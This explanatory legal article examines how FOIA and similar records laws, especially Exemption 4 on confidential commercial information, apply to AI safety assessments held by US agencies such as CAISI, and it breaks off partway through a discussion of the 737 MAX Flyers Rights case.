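# Freedom-of-information exemptions for AI safety assessments held by governments

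## How AI safety assessments become government records, and how records laws work

Freedom-of-information laws let the public ask for records that a government holds, and they set out the grounds on which officials may refuse. An AI safety assessment is a record of tests or analysis of whether an AI model could cause serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into computer networks or make a chemical weapon. The model's developer, a contractor, or government staff who ran the tests may have written it. In the United States, the main records law is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which dates from 1966 and applies to federal agencies. The states and the United Kingdom have their own versions.

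Suppose that a developer gives a federal testing office access to an unreleased model, along with a forty-page report on how well the model finds and exploits software flaws. A reporter then requests both the model and the report. Developers do share models this way. In *Fortune*, Forlini (2026) reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and that Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. The developer's report is almost certainly a record subject to FOIA, though officials may withhold much of it. Whether the model is also a record subject to FOIA depends partly on how the office got access to it.

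### How governments come to hold assessments

Voluntary testing agreements are the longest-running route by which AI safety assessments become federal records. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The unit has been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks as unclassified. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) concerned reports that CAISI had been ordered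 to stop publishing its findings, so a records request may be the only way to see some of the results.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump added a review before release by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or preclearance.

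California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires developers of the most capable models to send risk summaries and incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Because Cal OES is a state agency, requesters must seek these filings under the California Public Records Act (CPRA) rather than FOIA. SB 53 also contains its own exemption from disclosure.

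### Which records a requester can reach

FOIA gives access to "agency records". Under the test in the handbook chapter *Freedom of Information Act*, an agency must have created or obtained the document and must control it at the time of the request. The developer's report passes if CAISI has it on file. The testers' own score sheets, notes and draft conclusions also pass, since the agency created them. Files held by an outside firm can count too. Congress amended the definition of agency records in 2007, and *Procedural Requirements*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's guide to FOIA, points to guidance on records that a contractor maintains for an agency.

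It is harder to say whether a records request can reach the model itself. No court appears to have decided whether model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, are a "record". If the developer sent the weights to the agency, a requester can argue that the agency obtained a record. If the testers only sent queries to a model on the company's own servers, the agency never had the model, though it may well have the transcripts. Testers who erase the weights when they finish no longer have them under their control when a later request arrives.

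Under the same test, the public cannot use FOIA to obtain a record that a company keeps to itself, however much it bears on public safety. This includes an alarming evaluation result that a developer tells no one about. If a developer shows officials slides and then takes them back, the officials' notes may be the only record the government holds.

FOIA also limits which bodies must answer requests. It does not cover Congress or the courts, so a requester cannot use it to get a developer's safety report from a Senate committee, even if they can get the same report from CAISI. It covers some White House offices but not others. Federal appeals judges in Washington ask whether an office in the Executive Office of the President has substantial authority independent of the President, or only advises and assists him. As the Department of Justice summarises the cases, courts have held that FOIA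 covers the Office of Management and Budget but not the National Security Council or the Vice President's staff. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which has a part in the review under Executive Order 14409, has treated itself as covered by proposing its own request procedures in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

### From the request to the agency's answer

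NIST's instructions for the public, *Freedom of Information Act*, ask requesters only for a letter or e-mail with as much detail as possible about the records. The requester's identity and purpose do not affect the right of access, except that intelligence agencies may not release records to foreign governments. The text of FOIA in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* requires the letter to reasonably describe the records, so "the cyber report that company X gave CAISI in May" is a better description than "everything about AI risk". Purpose does affect fees. News organisations pay only for copying, with the first hundred pages free, and an agency must reduce or waive fees if disclosure would add significantly to public understanding of government and does not mainly serve a commercial interest.

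The agency then has 20 working days to decide whether it will comply and to tell the requester why. This period starts when the right part of the agency receives the request, and no later than ten days after any of the agency's designated request offices receives it. The agency may pause the period once to ask the requester for information, and again if it needs to clear up a question about fees. In what the statute calls "unusual circumstances", it can take ten more working days by giving written notice. If it needs still longer, it must give the requester a chance to narrow the request or agree on another timetable. An agency that misses the deadline generally can't charge search fees or, for a journalist, copying fees.

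Once an agency decides to release records, it must provide them "promptly", which the federal appeals court in Washington has taken to mean within days or a few weeks in the typical case, as FOIA Wiki's *Releasing Records* notes.

In practice, responses take much longer. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated records requests for journalists for more than a decade, reported in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* (September 2026) that the public filed a record 1.7 million requests in the last fiscal year, the backlog reached an all-time high in fiscal 2025, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request. With a delay that long, an unreleased model could easily be released and superseded before the agency responds to a request for a report on it.

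While the clock runs, the agency searches. At NIST the FOIA office logs the request and passes it to the program staff who may hold the records. Those staff look through their files, review what they find and send it back, and the FOIA office decides what to release. For the reporter's request, then, the people who search would probably be the ones who tested the model. The decision letter must name the exemptions on which the agency relies. FOIA has nine:

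| Exemption | What it covers | Bearing on AI safety assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Properly classified defense and foreign-policy information | Matters: classified cyber testing |
| 2 | Internal personnel rules and practices | Little |
| 3 | Information that another federal statute exempts | Matters: statutes on cybersecurity information |
| 4 | Trade secrets, and privileged or confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person | Matters: reports that a developer submits |
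| 5 | Internal government communications that a legal privilege protects | Matters: drafts, advice, staff recommendations |
| 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files, where release would clearly invade privacy | Minor: details about individual testers |
| 7 | Certain law-enforcement records | Only if investigators compiled the record |
| 8 | Reports on the supervision of banks and other financial institutions | None in the ordinary case |
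| 9 | Geological information about oil wells | None |

Exemption 4 applies most naturally to the developer's forty pages, though this depends largely on the meaning of "confidential", which the Supreme Court reinterpreted in 2019. It fits CAISI's own analysis less well, because the agency did not obtain that analysis from anyone. The agency would rely on Exemption 5 for internal drafts and recommendations.

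An exemption normally allows an agency to withhold a record but does not require it to. NIST tells requesters that officials can release a record even after finding that an exemption covers it. However, other laws may forbid the release. Officials cannot simply release classified test results, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authority.

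In 2016, Congress limited agencies' discretion to withhold exempt records. Under the foreseeable-harm rule, which FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* sets out, an agency may withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if the law prohibits disclosure. Showing that a record falls into an exempt category is no longer enough, and one court has held that the agency needs "a more particularized inquiry" into the harm that would follow from release. For example, Exemption 5 may well cover a draft CAISI evaluation that differs by a few words from the published version, but the agency would still have to explain what harm releasing the draft now would do.

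An agency cannot withhold a whole document because part of it is exempt. It must release any "reasonably segregable portion", meaning whatever it can sensibly separate from the exempt passages. In the forty-page report, an official might black out working attack code and the details of the developer's methods, but release the dates, the description of what the testers set out to measure and perhaps the general conclusions. Most of the report should be released if the exempt material is confined to two appendices, but there may be little left worth reading if it runs through nearly every sentence.

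Requesters can ask an agency to explain why it cannot separate the exempt parts of a document from the rest. Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), which sought documents on the review under Executive Order 14409, asked the agencies to state what proportion of any inseparable document was exempt and how the exempt material was spread through it. The nonprofit cited *Mead Data*, a 1977 appeals decision. Courts enforce the duty to separate and release material that is not exempt. In *Schiller v. NLRB* (1992), which the Department of Justice describes in its guidance on segregation, an agency had withheld five documents in full. The appeals judges read the documents, doubted that the exemptions covered every passage, and sent the case back because the lower court had not held the agency to that duty.

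### The appeal, the lawsuit and the Vaughn index

A requester who is refused records can appeal within the agency. The agency must allow at least 90 days to file the appeal and must decide it within 20 working days. For NIST records, the appeal goes to a lawyer at the Commerce Department, so someone outside the testing unit reviews the refusal. The requester can also seek mediation through the agency's FOIA liaison or the Office of Government Information Services, part of the National Archives.

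The requester can then sue in federal court where he or she lives or works, where the records are, or in the District of Columbia. The judge decides afresh (*de novo*) whether the exemption applies, so it is not enough for the agency's view to be defensible. The agency also bears the burden of proof, which makes sense because the requester has not seen the record and can hardly prove what is in it. In *Property of the People, Inc. et al v. Department of Justice* (2022), a federal district court quoted the Supreme Court on both points. A judge may read the disputed pages in private and order their release. If the requester substantially prevails, the court may make the government pay the legal fees, even if the agency gave in before any ruling.

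Agencies usually try to meet their burden by filing detailed declarations that identify the documents and explain the refusal, as the Department of Justice's *Litigation Considerations Part 2* describes. They often add a Vaughn index, named after the 1973 appeals court decision *Vaughn v. Rosen*. The index describes each withheld record and names the exemption claimed for it, so that the requester has specific claims to dispute.

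A dispute over the new federal review illustrates the procedure. Protect Democracy sent requests to ONCD and three other agencies on August 7, 2026, and asked for expedited processing, which an agency must grant or deny within ten days. It sued on September 1, 17 working days after the request and before the ordinary time limit had expired. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asked the court to enforce the faster timetable, arguing that the information would become outdated within weeks as new models passed through review. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026), filed the same day, would have required the agencies to complete their search by September 15 and produce all non-exempt records with a Vaughn index by September 30.

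The index came on October 30, twelve weeks after the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from the small specialist site Bot Mutiny, reviewed the index, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. ONCD, writing for all four agencies, withheld every page and said it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

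One entry is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, 2026, for which the government claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Another is a seven-page draft executive order, withheld under Exemption 5. The remaining 28 entries are messages to AI companies, totaling 46 pages, that identify trusted partners. The government claimed Exemptions 1, 3 and 4 for these messages.

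A list like this is still of some use to a requester. Protect Democracy now knows that a text of the framework exists, along with its length and date, and can contest the exemptions record by record. The group had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. No entry on the list matches that description, which might give the group grounds to question the search. However, the government wrote the descriptions itself, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the exemptions hold.

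## The Exemption 4 test after the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling

Courts read Exemption 4 as covering two categories of information. The first is trade secrets. The second is commercial or financial information that comes from a person outside the federal government and is privileged or confidential.

Much of the litigation has been about the word "confidential", which the Supreme Court did not interpret until June 2019. The Court read it broadly, so an agency no longer has to show that release would harm the company's competitive position. Requesters therefore have more reason to dispute whether information is "commercial" and to invoke the foreseeable-harm rule that Congress added in 2016.

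### Trade secrets

FOIA does not define a trade secret. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 4*, a chapter of the FOIA Wiki, gives two definitions courts have used. The older one, from a 1939 legal treatise, covers almost any information a business uses that gives it an edge over competitors who lack it. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, adopted a narrower one in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. FDA* (1983). It requires a secret, commercially valuable "plan, formula, process, or device" that a business uses to make its goods and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The information must also relate directly to the production process. The Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, uses the same definition, as do some trial courts elsewhere.

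In *Public Citizen*, medical device manufacturers had given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) health and safety data from clinical studies. The trial court treated the data as trade secrets under the broad definition, but the appeals court disagreed because the data had at most a tangential connection to how the devices were made. Prices, sales volumes and customer lists also fall outside the narrow definition. They may still count as commercial information, but the agency must then meet the exemption's other requirements to withhold them.

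Under either definition, the submitter must use the information in business, and the information must have commercial value and actually be secret. A court held that information in one aircraft company's documents on an antique airplane was no longer secret because the company had authorized the government to lend them to people who wanted to repair the model or make parts for it.

### "Obtained from a person" and "privileged"

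A "person" can be an individual, a company, an association or a public organisation other than a federal agency. Information that the federal government generated itself therefore does not meet this requirement. The hard cases are records in which officials have reworked what a company told them. Test reports by government staff can raise the same problem.

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes two audits that courts treated differently. In the first case, the court let an agency delete a contractor's cost data from an audit report because the company had supplied the data, or because a reader could use the report to work out what the company had supplied. The second audit examined a hospital's Medicare billing and included the agency's own analysis. The court held that the agency had not obtained that audit from the hospital.

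Another court applied similar reasoning to loans that the Federal Reserve Banks made to private banks. The information about each loan did not exist until the Reserve Banks decided to lend, so it did not come from the borrower, even though a reader might infer from the terms that the borrower had asked for at least that amount.

Courts have seldom interpreted "privileged". The word generally refers to information that a party could refuse to hand over in a civil lawsuit, such as a lawyer's confidential advice to a client. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, recognises only privileges created by the Constitution, a statute or the common law. It rejected a lender-borrower privilege, even though FOIA's legislative history mentioned one. An agency therefore usually has to show that an ordinary business record is confidential in order to withhold it.

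### How courts defined "confidential" before 2019

In FOIA's first years, some appeals judges asked only whether the government had promised to keep the information private. Others also asked whether the company customarily withheld it from the public.

The D.C. Circuit replaced these tests in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton* (1974). Relying on legislative history, the judges concluded that Exemption 4 served both to encourage people to give officials useful information and to protect those people from competitive disadvantage. Commercial information was therefore confidential only if its release was likely to do one of two things:

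- make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in the future; or
- cause substantial harm to the submitter's competitive position.

Later courts added a third ground, damage to the effectiveness of an agency's program. Under this test, an agency could not withhold a document just because the company had always kept it confidential. If the agency relied on competitive harm, it had to show how rivals could use the document and how much that would harm the company.

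In 1992, the full D.C. Circuit reconsidered the test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a dispute over nuclear plant safety reports that a consortium of utilities had prepared. The judges kept *National Parks*, mainly out of respect for precedent, but confined it to information that companies had to submit. If a company had volunteered the information, an agency could withhold it without proving harm, as long as the company would not customarily release it to the public.

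Most other appeals courts never adopted this distinction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019). They applied *National Parks* to everything. Requesters have some choice of where to sue, which could change the result.

Courts also disagreed about what counted as substantial harm. Some required a defined injury, such as lost market share, while others required only that competitors might use the information, even if the company suffered no further consequence. Justice Thomas complained about this disagreement in 2015, in a dissent that Justice Scalia joined.

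### *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*

The case that ended the *National Parks* test began when a reporter at the *Argus Leader*, a newspaper in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, asked the Department of Agriculture for five years of data on stores in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly the food-stamp program. The newspaper wanted the stores' names and addresses and the amount of benefits each store redeemed per year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts.

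The department first won under Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects. The Eighth Circuit, the regional appeals court, reversed that decision in 2014 because the statute in question did not cover these amounts. The department then argued under Exemption 4 that releasing the amounts would cause the stores substantial competitive harm.

The trial judge heard two days of evidence. The department called representatives of three retail chains and an officer of a grocers' association, who testified that stores customarily keep these figures private. It offered no specific evidence about the practices of the roughly 321,000 other retailers. The judge found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the data.

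The department decided not to appeal, so the Food Marketing Institute, a trade group for grocery retailers, intervened and appealed instead. It asked the Eighth Circuit to drop *National Parks* and use the dictionary meaning of "confidential". The court refused in 2018, and the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in January 2019.

The justices held that the trade group had standing, meaning the right to bring the appeal. The newspaper had argued that it did not, because a win would only let the department choose to withhold the data, and the department could still release them. But the government had told the justices that it would not disclose the data unless a court ordered it to, so a win would give the group what it wanted. The justices also thought that disclosure would probably cost the stores some money, since rivals could use the data to win customers.

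Justice Gorsuch wrote for a majority of six. FOIA does not define "confidential", so he asked what the word ordinarily meant when Congress passed the law in 1966. Dictionaries of the time defined it as "private" or "secret". They also suggested two conditions that information might have to meet to stay confidential once shared: its owner customarily keeps it private, or at least closely held, and the recipient gives some assurance that it will stay secret.

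Gorsuch reasoned that the first condition is necessary because information is hardly confidential if its owner shares it freely. The majority did not decide whether the second is also necessary. The grocers met both, since they did not publish the figures and the government had long promised to keep them private.

None of the dictionaries or early cases mentioned substantial competitive harm. In the majority's view, the court in *National Parks* went to the legislative history before reading the statute, then read that history selectively, drawing on testimony about a different bill that never became law. Gorsuch called the approach a relic of a "bygone era of statutory construction". He also saw no good reason for the court in *Critical Mass* to give one word in one statute two very different meanings.

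The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* (October 2019) sets out the newspaper's other arguments for keeping the old result. The newspaper argued that "confidential commercial information" was already a legal term of art in 1966, covering only information whose release would do substantial competitive harm. The majority answered that this phrase does not appear in Exemption 4, and that the newspaper had rearranged the words to produce it. The newspaper also cited Congress's later use of similar language in other statutes as possible evidence that it approved of *National Parks*. The majority saw nothing in those statutes to show what Congress meant in 1966. Finally, the newspaper cited the rule that courts should read FOIA's exemptions narrowly. The majority replied that an exemption deserves a "fair reading", and that judges may not add limits to it or expand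 it.

The Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government "under an assurance of privacy". The words "at least" leave open whether private information still counts as confidential when the government has given no assurance.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justices Ginsburg and Sotomayor, agreed that *National Parks* required too much harm but would have kept a harm requirement. He proposed a third condition, that release must cause "genuine harm to an owner's economic or business interests". Embarrassment would not be enough. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), Breyer's central point is that FOIA exists to give people information they cannot get elsewhere, so a company's secrecy alone cannot justify withholding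 it. He wrote that a tool for examining dealings between government and business "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so".

Gorsuch answered that this was a policy argument for broad disclosure, and that Breyer's dictionary definitions came from the specialised field of national security classification. He wrote that Congress had wanted to balance disclosure against other interests, which may include assuring companies that officials will protect their information, so that they cooperate with federal programs.

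The ruling interprets a statute, so Congress could reverse it. The Congressional Research Service noted that lawmakers could write the *National Parks* test into FOIA, adopt a different one, or pass a separate law on business information.

### What the Justice Department told agencies to do

In its October 2019 guidance, the Justice Department told agencies to stop applying the competitive-harm test. Because the Supreme Court had not decided whether an assurance is necessary, the department advised agencies to still consider both conditions as sound administrative practice. It also issued a step-by-step guide for officials.

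Officials first determine how the submitter treats the information. They can often tell from the records themselves or from what they know of the company's practices. They can also ask the company, or an industry body if there are too many submitters to ask individually, as in the SNAP case.

They then look for an express or implied assurance of privacy. An agency gives an express assurance by telling the submitter directly that it will keep the information private, posting a general notice to that effect on its website, or saying so in a regulation. If there is an express assurance and the company itself keeps the information private, the Department of Justice considers the test met.

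An agency can instead notify submitters that it intends to publish what they send, and the information then loses its confidential character when they submit it. Agencies can therefore do much to settle whether information is confidential before anyone files a request. The nondisclosure terms in Executive Order 14409 may do this for models under federal review.

Implied assurances are harder to identify. The department borrowed its approach to them from *Department of Justice v. Landano* (1993), in which the Supreme Court interpreted "confidential" in the part of Exemption 7 that protects informants. The FBI wanted courts to presume that everyone who helps a criminal investigation speaks in confidence. The Court refused because some of what the FBI hears is routine, but it allowed courts to infer a promise of confidentiality from circumstances such as the nature of the crime and the source's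 relation to it. It also held that a person can speak in confidence while knowing that a limited number of others will learn what was said.

For business records, this means looking at how the government has treated similar information and the program it belongs to. A long history of protecting a type of record can amount to an implied assurance of confidentiality. If an agency has usually released such records, a company can't normally expect confidentiality unless officials expressly promised it. The department added that a company will often struggle to claim confidentiality for the prices the government pays it, because those prices reflect the government's own actions.

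This guidance is the executive branch's reading of the ruling, and judges decide Exemption 4 disputes afresh. They have not settled the main open question, which is whether an assurance is necessary. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the D.C. Circuit has declined to decide it, and in March 2024 a federal trial judge in Washington still described the point as unclear.

### What counts as "commercial"

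A company can now establish confidentiality largely by customarily keeping information private, so a requester may do better to argue that the information is not commercial. This argument succeeded, at least for a time, in the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* (2023).

The watchdog group CREW had asked the Bureau of Prisons for records on its purchases of pentobarbital, a drug used in federal executions. The bureau withheld anything that might identify its suppliers, including their names and contract details such as prices, quantities and lot numbers. The trial judge accepted that the names were commercial because publicity could expose the companies to harassment, cost them business or drive them out of the market.

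The appeals judges reversed, holding that information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning that it must have a commercial function or nature. Commercial consequences from its release are not enough. Judge Pillard's opinion rests mainly on grammar and on a comparison with FOIA's other exemptions. In Exemption 4, "commercial" describes the information. Exemption 6 covers certain files "the disclosure of which" would invade privacy, so Congress knew how to make an exemption depend on the effects of disclosure but did not do so in Exemption 4.

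The bureau also worried that publicity would make the drug harder to buy. The D.C. Circuit held that this concern did not bring the suppliers' names within Exemption 4, which does not refer to the government's own interests. Congress could pass a law to keep such suppliers secret, as Arkansas, Mississippi and Texas have done.

The decision does not make safety information generally available. The judges gave "commercial" its ordinary meaning, which covers information about exchanging goods or services or making a profit. They also relied on two older rulings about safety. In *Public Citizen*, the medical device data that did not qualify as trade secrets still counted as commercial, because the manufacturers needed them to win approval to sell their products. In *Critical Mass*, an earlier panel had found the nuclear safety reports commercial because they described how the utilities ran their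 plants, assessed vendors' products and recorded safety problems. A requester who wants a company's data on the dangers of its own product therefore starts at a disadvantage in arguing that the data are not commercial.

Courts have found that other information is not commercial. In 2002, the D.C. Circuit ruled that a state agency's records of owl sightings were not commercial, although the state had supplied them under a cooperative agreement with federal officials. The law forbade the state to sell the data. A court also found that aircraft tail numbers were not commercial, even though someone might use them to guess at a company's business dealings. The research designs of noncommercial scientists did not qualify either, because a scientist's interest in recognition is different from a company's interest in trade.

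CREW won on appeal, but the judges found only that the bureau had not proved its case, and they sent the dispute back. In March 2024, Judge Friedrich held that the names were commercial, as the Department of Justice's *Citizens for Resp. & Ethics in Wash. v. DOJ* (2024) reports. A name in a government contract reveals that a particular company sold a particular product to a particular customer. The judge acknowledged that many company names would not qualify.

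CREW agreed that the contract terms were commercial but denied that they were confidential, so the bureau had to show that the terms could reveal the suppliers' identities. It explained how someone could match delivery dates or lot numbers against public sources such as the FDA's registration system. Judge Friedrich accepted this explanation, and the bureau did not have to prove that anyone would certainly succeed.

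Requesters won a clearer victory in July 2025, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*. A nonprofit news organisation had asked for reports in which federal contractors listed their employees by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. The Labor Department released the reports of contractors that did not object and withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that did.

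The Ninth Circuit described two ways information can be commercial. It may be made for sale, like a consultancy's market report, or it may describe an exchange of goods or services for profit, as customer lists, prices and product safety records do. No one claimed that the contractors had made their workforce reports to sell them, so the Labor Department had to show that the reports described such an exchange.

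The department argued that the reports indirectly revealed commercial information. Allied Universal, a security company, sells hours of guards' time, so the number of guards it employs affects how much it can sell. The judges replied that sales also depend on wages, schedules, overheads and other facts missing from the reports. Combining several years of reports did not make the connection more direct. The judges rejected the department's argument that diverse companies recruit better and innovate more for the same reason.

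The Ninth Circuit upheld the order to release the reports but rejected part of the reasoning of the trial judge, William Alsup. He had looked for commercially valuable information whose release would hurt the contractors. The appeals judges held that Exemption 4 requires neither commercial value nor competitive harm. Requesters therefore cannot defeat a claim that information is "commercial" simply by showing that competitors would gain nothing from it.

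The two appeals courts largely agree, and the Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the CREW opinion. How much a reader may infer from a document is more open to argument. Judge Friedrich thought a supplier's name in a contract revealed a sale directly, while the Ninth Circuit found that a headcount revealed only one of several things that affect sales. Both appeals courts still say that judges should read FOIA's exemptions narrowly, although in *Argus Leader* the Supreme Court insisted on a fair reading. The D.C. Circuit also acknowledged, quoting *Argus Leader*, that the exemptions serve FOIA's purposes just as the duty to disclose does.

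### Whether an agency must still show harm

The foreseeable-harm rule did not apply in *Argus Leader* because the newspaper had filed its request before the 2016 amendment, so the Supreme Court did not discuss the rule. Briefs supporting the newspaper argued that the rule might greatly limit the effect of a ruling against the newspaper.

This depends on which interest Exemption 4 protects. If it protects confidentiality itself, releasing any confidential record harms that interest, and the rule adds almost nothing. If it protects the submitter's business, the agency has to explain how release would harm it, so the amendment imposes something close to Justice Breyer's third condition.

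Trial judges have ruled both ways. In *American Small Business League v. Department of Defense*, Judge Alsup held that the protected interest was the information's privacy. Because a company had kept the information in confidence and given it to the government with implied assurances of confidentiality, he found that its release would cause the relevant harm. He later ordered the release of the workforce reports because he thought they lacked commercial value.

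Chief Judge Howell took the other view in Washington in 2019, in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. U.S. Customs & Border Protection*. She wrote that an agency must explain how releasing the specific information would harm an interest that Exemption 4 protects. Her example was genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests that would discourage others from sharing similar information, and she cited Breyer's opinion for the phrase "genuine harm." In another early case, the court rejected the government's argument that applying the rule to Exemption 4 at all would make *Argus Leader* meaningless.

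The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, mostly sided with Howell's reading in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). It held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests in information it keeps in confidence. The government had argued that the protected interest was "simply 'confidentiality'". The judges found this contrary to the statute's structure and to common sense, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

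However, the requester lost. He had argued that the government should have to show a measurable loss of economic value, but the Second Circuit did not require this. It accepted that competitors would benefit from the information and that this would necessarily harm the company. Such harm is easier to show than the substantial harm that *National Parks* required. The grocers in *Argus Leader* would probably have met this standard, since the Supreme Court thought disclosure was likely to help their rivals win customers.

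Judge Friedrich applied Howell's formula to the pentobarbital suppliers in 2024 and again found enough harm. The government had explained that companies identified as suppliers commonly face harassment, threats and bad publicity, which lead to commercial decline. The D.C. Circuit had said that similar consequences could not make the names commercial, but once the judge had found the names commercial for another reason, these consequences could help justify withholding them. A company that fears public backlash can use this reasoning, though under Breyer's version it would have to show lost business, not just embarrassment.

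In 2025, the Ninth Circuit found that the workforce reports were not commercial, so it did not decide what the foreseeable-harm rule requires or whether the rule incorporates the protections of the Trade Secrets Act. Requesters in California therefore still face uncertainty on a point that *Seife* settled for those in New York.

### The current test

An agency that wants to rely on Exemption 4, or a judge who reviews its decision, can work through these questions:

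1. Is the information a trade secret? In the D.C. and Tenth Circuits, it must relate directly to how a business makes its products. If it is a trade secret, go to question 6.
2. If not, is it commercial or financial in itself? Commercial consequences of disclosure are not enough.
3. Did the agency obtain it from a person outside the federal government?
4. Does the submitter customarily and actually keep it private? If not, the agency can withhold it only if it is privileged.
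5. If the agency claims that it is confidential, did the government expressly or implicitly assure the submitter of privacy? The Supreme Court has not decided whether this is necessary. The Justice Department treats advance notice of publication as defeating the claim.
6. Does the agency reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest that Exemption 4 protects, or does another law forbid release? In the Second Circuit, the interest is the submitter's commercial or financial one, and an advantage to competitors can be enough. Other courts disagree or have not decided.

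## Which AI assessment records Exemption 4 covers

Exemption 4 protects a developer's own test report much better than it protects the government's findings about the same model. An agency can use it only for information "obtained from a person" outside the federal government, but when CAISI staff run a test, they produce the result themselves. Requesters should therefore be able to get at least part of what those staff write, unless it would reveal something the developer told them or another exemption applies.

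Courts do not appear to have ruled on an Exemption 4 claim for an AI safety assessment, so any estimate of such a claim's strength has to rely on cases about other products. The closest case concerns the Boeing 737 MAX.

### A developer's own test report

A developer that sends CAISI a report on how well its unreleased model finds software flaws is clearly a "person". The report is probably commercial too, since it concerns the safety of a product the developer means to sell, as the medical device data in *Public Citizen* did. The claim then depends on whether the report is "confidential". If nobody outside the company has seen the model or the report, the developer can easily show that it keeps the information private. If CAISI also promised to keep the report confidential, it doesn't matter whether Exemption 4 requires such a promise. No other kind of assessment record gives an agency a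 stronger Exemption 4 claim.

Parts of the report may also be trade secrets. A description of how the developer trained the model or built the filters that block dangerous requests relates directly to how it makes its product. A score on a hacking test describes what the finished product can do, so under the D.C. Circuit's narrow definition it is probably not a trade secret.

The claim gets weaker once the developer publishes the same information. Many developers release a model with a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. A company cannot treat a fact as private after publishing it there. If the card gives the model's score as 31 out of 40 hacking tasks, CAISI has no good ground for blacking out that score in the developer's report, even if the developer sent the report in confidence months earlier. CAISI would also struggle to explain how releasing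 a score that is already public could cause harm.

However, the developer loses its claim to confidentiality only for the information it publishes. A system card might state that a model fell short of the company's threshold for dangerous biological capabilities but omit the transcripts, failed attempts and expert reviews behind that conclusion, and the developer can still claim that those are confidential. A requester does best to match specific passages in the card to the subjects the report is likely to cover.

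The case is harder when a developer has published a certain test result for every previous model but leaves it out of the card for a new one. The developer would say that it actually kept this result private. The requester could reply that the Supreme Court's test also depends on how the company customarily treats such results, and that this company customarily publishes them.

### Results that CAISI produces itself

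When CAISI runs its own tests on a developer's model, whether Exemption 4 covers the results depends on whether they were "obtained from a person." Government staff created the score by measuring it, much as the Federal Reserve Banks created the details of their loans by deciding to lend. On that reasoning, the agency has a weak case for withholding CAISI's scores and conclusions, and a stronger one for withholding any passage from which a reader could work out what the developer supplied.

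A developer would probably answer that it supplied the model, so whatever the model does in a test is information obtained from the developer. This argument is somewhat persuasive for transcripts, because the model's replies come from the company's system, but less so for an evaluation of those replies. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) points out that federal researchers also crash-test cars and share the data with the public. It would be odd to say that the carmaker supplied those results.

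Judge Tatel's opinion for a D.C. Circuit panel in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) is the best guide to how judges would handle this dispute. Two 737 MAX airliners crashed within about five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the plane, Boeing changed the plane's flight-control software, manuals and training, and the FAA let it fly again in November 2020.

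Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked for the documents the FAA had relied on. The agency found more than 100 and released some, but withheld or blacked out most under Exemption 4. The trial judge found that the FAA had applied the exemption properly, according to the Justice Department's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2021), and the appeals judges agreed.

Four of the documents contained the FAA's own comments. Flyers Rights argued that the FAA could not have obtained its own comments from Boeing. The judges agreed, but held that Exemption 4 still protects information from a company when officials include it in their own documents. They relied on *Gulf & Western Industries v. United States*, a 1979 decision that let an agency black out a contractor's data in a report the agency had written. An FAA official had sworn that the comments would also reveal proprietary information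 from Boeing.

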